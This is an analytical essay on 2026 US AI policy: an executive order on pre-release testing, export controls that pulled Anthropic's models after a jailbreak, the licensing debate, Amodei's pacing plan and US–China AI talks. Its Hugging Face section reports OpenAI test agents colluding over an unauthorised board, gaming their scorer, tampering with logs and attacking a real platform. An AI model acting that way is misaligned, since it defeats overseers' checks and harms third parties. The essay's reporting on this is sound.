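Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. Much of the rest of the order directs agencies to defend their own computers.

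Commentators disagreed about which side the order favored. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong, called it a fairly major win for officials worried about safety, though its author thought the order was a mistake. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that supporters of rapid AI development were still in charge. The order's text fits the second view better, because it required nothing of companies. Ten days later, however, the government acted much more strictly.

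### Anthropic withdraws two models

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was open only to trusted security partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of those partners, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House on 12 June, and Trump agreed to act (PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*).

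At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. The order required the company to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those inside the United States and those it employed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the jailbreak had exposed only minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same tasks, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the government removed Fable 5 for something that weaker models still on sale could also do. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it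 also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

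On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

### Does this amount to licensing?

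Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the United States now has a licensing system for frontier AI in practice, meaning that companies must get the government's permission before they act. He gives his reasons in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. No single measure created the system, but after the government took Anthropic's models off the market, other companies had good reason to treat its requests as orders. Two weeks later, OpenAI waited for approval, although no law required it to.

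Conservatives have made the same argument. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the June order as the start of an involuntary approval system. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

The administration denies it. Section 3(c) of the order rules out using that section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

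The denial accurately describes the order but not what happened next. Section 3(c) limits only its own section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could use export controls ten days later without contradicting the order. The result may be worse for companies than ordinary licensing, because a licensing law would normally tell them what they had to prove and how to appeal.

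The legal basis also looks weak. Export-control law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that this rule fits AI models badly, since users receive answers that did not exist when the government imposed the controls. The government could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 Trump's officials had rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered model weights. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days.

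The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August but showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It also calls for companies to limit their employees' access to a model during the review and to log who uses it. In September, Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner warns that a president could hypothetically use secret rules to favour friendly companies, or to give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. The public could not easily discover such favouritism.

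### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that the agents did this on their own to steal the solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in environments meant to isolate them from one another, but the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the exercises. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating,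 and tried to tamper with its logs. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR's account is more worrying than OpenAI's. OpenAI described agents stealing answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. An agent that studies and deceives the system checking its work could do the same on work that matters more than a test.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could redact their report. They wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions (republished by beSpacific, 2026). One commenter on a copy of the report on LessWrong wanted investigators to have the kind of access that federal officials get after a plane crash.

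Press coverage soon connected the break-in with other cases. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had reported agents escaping test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. When Conner wrote about the August framework, he cited "rogue model hacking incidents" as a reason for Congress to act. Two new bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, already addressed some of the problems he raised. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good was almost the same in September as in March.

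In the autumn, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission was using its existing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it punish a company that misleads customers about its safeguards. That is different from setting a standard for containing agents.

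California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that inadequate precautions made the break-in foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents better, even if Congress does nothing.

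### Why Washington changed course

National security concerns best explain the timing. The bankers' meeting took place on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and the first reports of an oversight order followed within a month. The tests in the June order also fit this explanation, since they cover only hacking ability. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent's concern about the financial system also persuaded Wiles to reopen talks with Anthropic. Bank failures are a familiar danger, and this White House finds a Treasury Secretary more persuasive than a computer scientist warning about extinction.

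However, officials treated similar dangers differently. Kahn found that they had examined OpenAI's plans to expand access to GPT-5.5 less closely than Anthropic's plans for Mythos, although the models were almost equally capable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June withdrawal was mostly another attack on a company the administration disliked. Hostility may explain why officials acted so abruptly on thin evidence, but it does not explain the limits on GPT-5.6, whose developer was on better terms with the White House.

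Rivalry with China pushed policy in both directions. In May, Trump gave it as his reason for not signing the order. In June, reported concern about China's access to Anthropic's model helped bring about the export controls, according to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). But the rivalry was just as intense in 2025, when the administration opposed safety rules, so it explains the form of the measures, such as a ban aimed at foreigners, better than it explains the administration's reversal.

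Company lobbying changed the details. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg delayed the order by 12 days, and the final version gave the government a third of the time that the draft had allowed. Anthropic says it worked with several agencies for ten weeks as they developed their approach. Sacks's theory that Anthropic wanted rules to hurt its rivals fits the outcome badly, because Anthropic was the first company to lose a product. Amazon's call to the White House had the most direct effect, but it led to only one intervention, after the policy had already changed.

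Public pressure is the weakest explanation for the timing. Most Americans had wanted more regulation for years, and opinion did not shift sharply that April. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to require testing of powerful models, and he still backed out. The next day, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government tests before release. The institute campaigns for such tests, but other polls had similar results. This support probably made the order safer to sign in June.

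Experts influenced the federal response indirectly. Washington could respond quickly because others had already worked out how to test models before release. Biden's order, Britain's institute and CAISI provided examples, and officials reportedly considered a review process similar to Britain's. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal was available before the problem arose. Even without Mythos, GPT-5.5 would probably have caused similar alarm within weeks. But officials would have had to invent a response in the middle of the alarm if no one had done the earlier work on testing.

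### Which recommendations Washington followed

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports a call, made two days before the June withdrawal, for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. After the agent incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute, asked for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about how companies use models internally. Anthropic and Conner both wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous release, but only under clear rules set by law.

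| Recommendation | Federal response by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government access before release | Adopted, voluntary on paper |
| Tests of hacking ability | Adopted, with a classified benchmark |
| Tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research | Not in the June order |
| Mandatory testing by outsiders | Not adopted |
| Mandatory incident reports and investigations | Not in the June order |
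| Public legal rules for blocking a release | Secret framework and case-by-case decisions |

CAISI also evaluates models for some other risks under its voluntary agreements, and the secret framework might cover more than the order does. But the government acted most firmly on the use of AI to attack computers, the danger it had seen demonstrated in April.

The framework would also have done little about the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were running inside OpenAI, so a review 30 days before release could have come too late. And the framework excludes open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the same month the White House finished the framework.

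## The September 2026 call to slow AI development and the Trump–Xi summit

The Hugging Face break-in helped persuade Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the whole industry should slow down. In September 2026 he published a plan for doing so, and two of his main rivals welcomed it. Two weeks later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Their agreement came mostly from diplomacy that had begun months before Amodei wrote his plan, though it resembled the plan's last part.

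### From Anthropic's warnings to a plan

Anthropic had spent the summer arguing that AI was starting to speed up its own development. On 4 June it published a report on recursive self-improvement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the report arguably more important than the company's dispute with the government over Fable 5. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that Mythos left no doubt that AI models were now strategically important, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far away. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his warning about extinction in September.

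Amodei's plan appeared on 12 September, the same day as Chen's (2026) report, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he gave two reasons for now wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

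He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen in order.

| Step | Who has to act | What had happened by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access inside each company | Each company alone, though Amodei wanted governments to require it | Anthropic and OpenAI had made agreements with evaluators |
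| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | Large American companies had joined a voluntary accord on controls and audits |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments, with attention to verification | The United States and other democracies | The United States and China had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel |

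Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. The measures that would slow a company down all depended on other companies or on governments. This is consistent with Anthropic's reason in February for dropping its promise to pause. It also means Anthropic could support pacing for years without slowing down.

Amodei also argued that extra time would be more useful now than it would have been in 2023. Models were then too weak, he said, to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now study real cases of misbehaviour. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research.

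The employees' statement probably influenced the plan. Amodei used its title to name his goal, linked to it, and shared its view that a slowdown would need government help and international agreement. But he was also describing events inside his own company that he would have known about without the statement. Its main effect may have been to show him that many people at rival companies would support him.

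### Why critics suspected self-interest

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the idea as gaining support among the heads of the largest AI companies. Their support committed them to little, however, because the steps that would limit their companies needed other people's consent.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued in detail against trusting Amodei to answer that question. Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf believed that Amodei's concern was genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The plan would also require rivals to adopt testing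 that Anthropic already did.

Pacing could help the leading company. If every developer slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead and spends less to defend it. Amodei himself presented preserving commercial advantage as a merit of coordination. An ordinary cartel would attract its members for the same reason, so the details of any coordination matter more than anyone's sincerity.

Karpf's main criticism concerned the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have power because the law puts them there. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's employees at the next desk may soon apply for a job there. Karpf thought the arrangement would look less like bank supervision and more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

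He was less fair in saying that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to ask for legal speed limits. Still, Karpf warned that Anthropic might revise its proposals when they became inconvenient, and the company had recently abandoned its promise to pause.

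### A lawsuit and a proposed ban

Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer, and a slowdown could leave subscribers with a worse product than competition would have. But the subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and executives can say similar things in public without making one.

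Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing release schedules with rivals, which makes a joint slowdown more dependent on the government.

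Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. If so, the precursor list would make the bill much stricter than the scientists' 2025 superintelligence statement, which called for a ban on something nobody had yet built.

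The bill has not become law. In November Casar, who wanted to ban superintelligence, named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That brought him closer to Amodei, who was asking for speed limits on the same process but still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Trump accepts audits but not a slowdown

Trump, who had begun to call AI "super intelligence", told the United Nations in September that he opposed limits on the pace of its development. After meeting Xi that week, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report.

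On 29 September, however, the White House announced an executive order and an accord with leading companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia at the meeting, and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Vice President J. D. Vance praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

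Amodei later noted that the accord encouraged steps similar to his proposal for evaluators, so the administration had accepted something close to the least demanding part of his plan within 17 days. Most Americans polled by Quinnipiac that week wanted companies to slow down or stop, but the accord on audits let the White House respond to public worry without asking any company to do either.

### Talks between the governments, 2024 to May 2026

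American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as friendly but says it produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls on chips. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team. Geopolitechs inferred that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady overall relations, while the Americans saw them as specialised work on risk.

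That November, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader gave up a weapon or accepted inspections, but the statement was still useful because each military could plan on the assumption that the other did not openly intend to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.

The governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, though the White House had not yet formally announced it. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found similar differences between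 the Chinese and American accounts of the whole summit and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned talks had the narrow purpose of keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington

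Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, finally discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names the two men as the leads. Diplomats and security officials had led the talks in Geneva. Economic negotiators have better access to both presidents, but they may be tempted to give up progress on AI in exchange for concessions on soybeans or tariffs.

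Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's account of the outcome, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account.

| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits |
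| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

The accounts agree on almost everything except the name. The White House said China had accepted Trump's term, but China's state news agency did not use it. The difference could matter later, because scientists use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, while Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Neither text makes clear whether an accident with an ordinary chatbot would count as an "SI incident".

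The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### What would count as an incident?

A hotline for AI incidents is useful only if both sides know which incidents warrant a call. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), shows how much the number of incidents depends on the definition. Stanford's AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in all of 2025, while the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026 alone, about ten a day. If the hotline were used for every such case, the people monitoring it would soon lose interest, but if it were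 reserved for catastrophes, it might not be used until too late.

Wang thought the harder question was who would decide what counts as a serious threat to national security. If the United States alone could decide, China might have to report accidents at its companies without learning about comparable American ones. Each government also has reasons to withhold warnings, since a warning about a model might reveal what the model can do or how its developer lost control of it.

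*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November AI dialogue discuss?"), from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the two sides still had to settle: a shared way to grade risks, a list of events to report, a deadline for reporting them, and consequences for a government that failed to report. A Chinese source involved in the negotiations said that time had been short and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November.

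Wang linked the channel to a near miss at sea. By his account of a CNN story, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the spring of 2026, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks.

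Neither government has connected the two events, although the dates suggest a link. Chinese experts had already proposed an incident channel in May. The story helps explain why a channel might be needed, but it is weaker evidence of why the governments agreed to one.

### Did the November round take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the next round of the separate US–China AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said on 10 November that the summit would advance that dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models and create a direct alert channel. As of 17 November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China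 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the next round only as planned for November.

The clearest reported result was the presidents' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent described to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November. This went beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the scope in two ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions", and AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second wording is narrower and could exclude most of an army's daily activity.

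*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Human involvement is also a low standard, since people were involved throughout the cargo-ship episode and most of them believed the chatbot.

Accounts of the rest of the meeting are less detailed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, reports agreement on guardrails but doesn't describe them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the wider Asia-Pacific summit, while Xi asked for cooperation and human control. Both reports could be true, since Trump has tended to accept private arrangements with Xi more readily than rules that bind everyone.

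### How much came from the experts?

AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* collects proposals that several Chinese scholars published around the Beijing summit in May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She wanted narrower cooperation, including exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises, shared terminology and communication about AI incidents. She worried, among other things, that a country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

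Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed extending the nuclear statement to other nuclear powers and making it more detailed. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted incident reporting and early warning, but only on equal terms. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had defined alone.

| Proposal | Who made it | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
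| A way to communicate about AI incidents | Xiao and Cai | Agreed, with no public threshold |
| Exchanges on testing models | Xiao and Cai | Expected by Bessent, with no published result |
| A wider and more detailed nuclear statement | Sun | A broader understanding on military AI, with little detail |
| Red lines on self-copying and deception | Chinese and Western scientists, in 2024 | Absent from the September accounts |
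| Coordination on the pace of AI | Amodei | Absent from the September accounts |

The incident channel is the best evidence of expert influence, because it came four months after Xiao and Cai proposed something very similar. But the idea was not very distinctive. Rival powers have used hotlines since the Cold War, and any official looking for a modest agreement might have thought of one. The evidence that Amodei caused the agreement is much weaker, because he published his plan only eight days before the New York talks, and the governments had already agreed to a dialogue in May.

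The July break-in, in which 700 agents attacked a real company, may have had more effect than any proposal. It made the danger of runaway agents more concrete than any scientist had. In May Bessent talked about keeping models from criminals and terrorists. By 21 September he was discussing a hotline and a common understanding of major risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). Experts had still contributed by giving officials terms for this danger, and TC260 had added the same kind of behaviour to China's Framework in September.

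The influence of unofficial dialogues is harder to establish. Scientists and former officials from both countries have met for years in "track two" talks, partly so that governments can later borrow their ideas. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, consulted core participants in such talks after the Washington summit and found them more optimistic than a few months earlier. This shows that they were close enough to the process for the account to ask their opinion, but not that they wrote any of what came out of it.

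Others hoped to influence the next round. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try cooperating with China before Washington did. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. His idea overlaps with Bessent's plan to compare testing methods, but a shared method would not by itself require anyone to withhold a model that failed.

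### How each side uses the rivalry against restraint

Trump argues that guardrails and competition are incompatible. Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He did not think competition should affect the understanding on military AI. The administration has therefore accepted limits where an accident could start a war, but has resisted limits on the pace of development.

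Amodei shares more of this view than his call for coordination might suggest. In an earlier paper on the competition with China, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Amodei wants both talks with China and continued export controls on chips. These policies are consistent from an American point of view, because a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of that lead to work on safety. To the Chinese government, the same policy can look like a request to slow down from people who are already trying to hold China back.

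Cai voiced a version of this suspicion when she warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. Xiao thought the problem was the idea of an AI race, because it weakens the incentive to be careful. So Chinese experts do not all use the rivalry as a reason to refuse restraint, but they are unlikely to accept restraint that keeps China in second place.

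Both governments have tried to keep the technology dispute from ending the talks. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", training a model on the answers of a rival's model, but China still joined the talks. Wang reports that the American trade representative kept chip controls off the agenda. In November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened those controls again. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes an hour of warm remarks and an unresolved dispute over chips.

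The strength of the rivalry argument depends partly on the size of the American lead, and people who make the argument describe that lead very differently. Trump said in May that the United States was ahead "by a lot". Wang, citing the 2026 AI Index, noted that the best American chatbot would beat the best Chinese one in only about 55% of users' comparisons. That test measures which answers people prefer, so it may miss a larger gap in hacking or research. A large lead would give American companies time to spare for safety, while a small one would make slowing down alone riskier but an agreement with China more valuable. Trump argues against restraint as if the lead were small, even though he says it is large.
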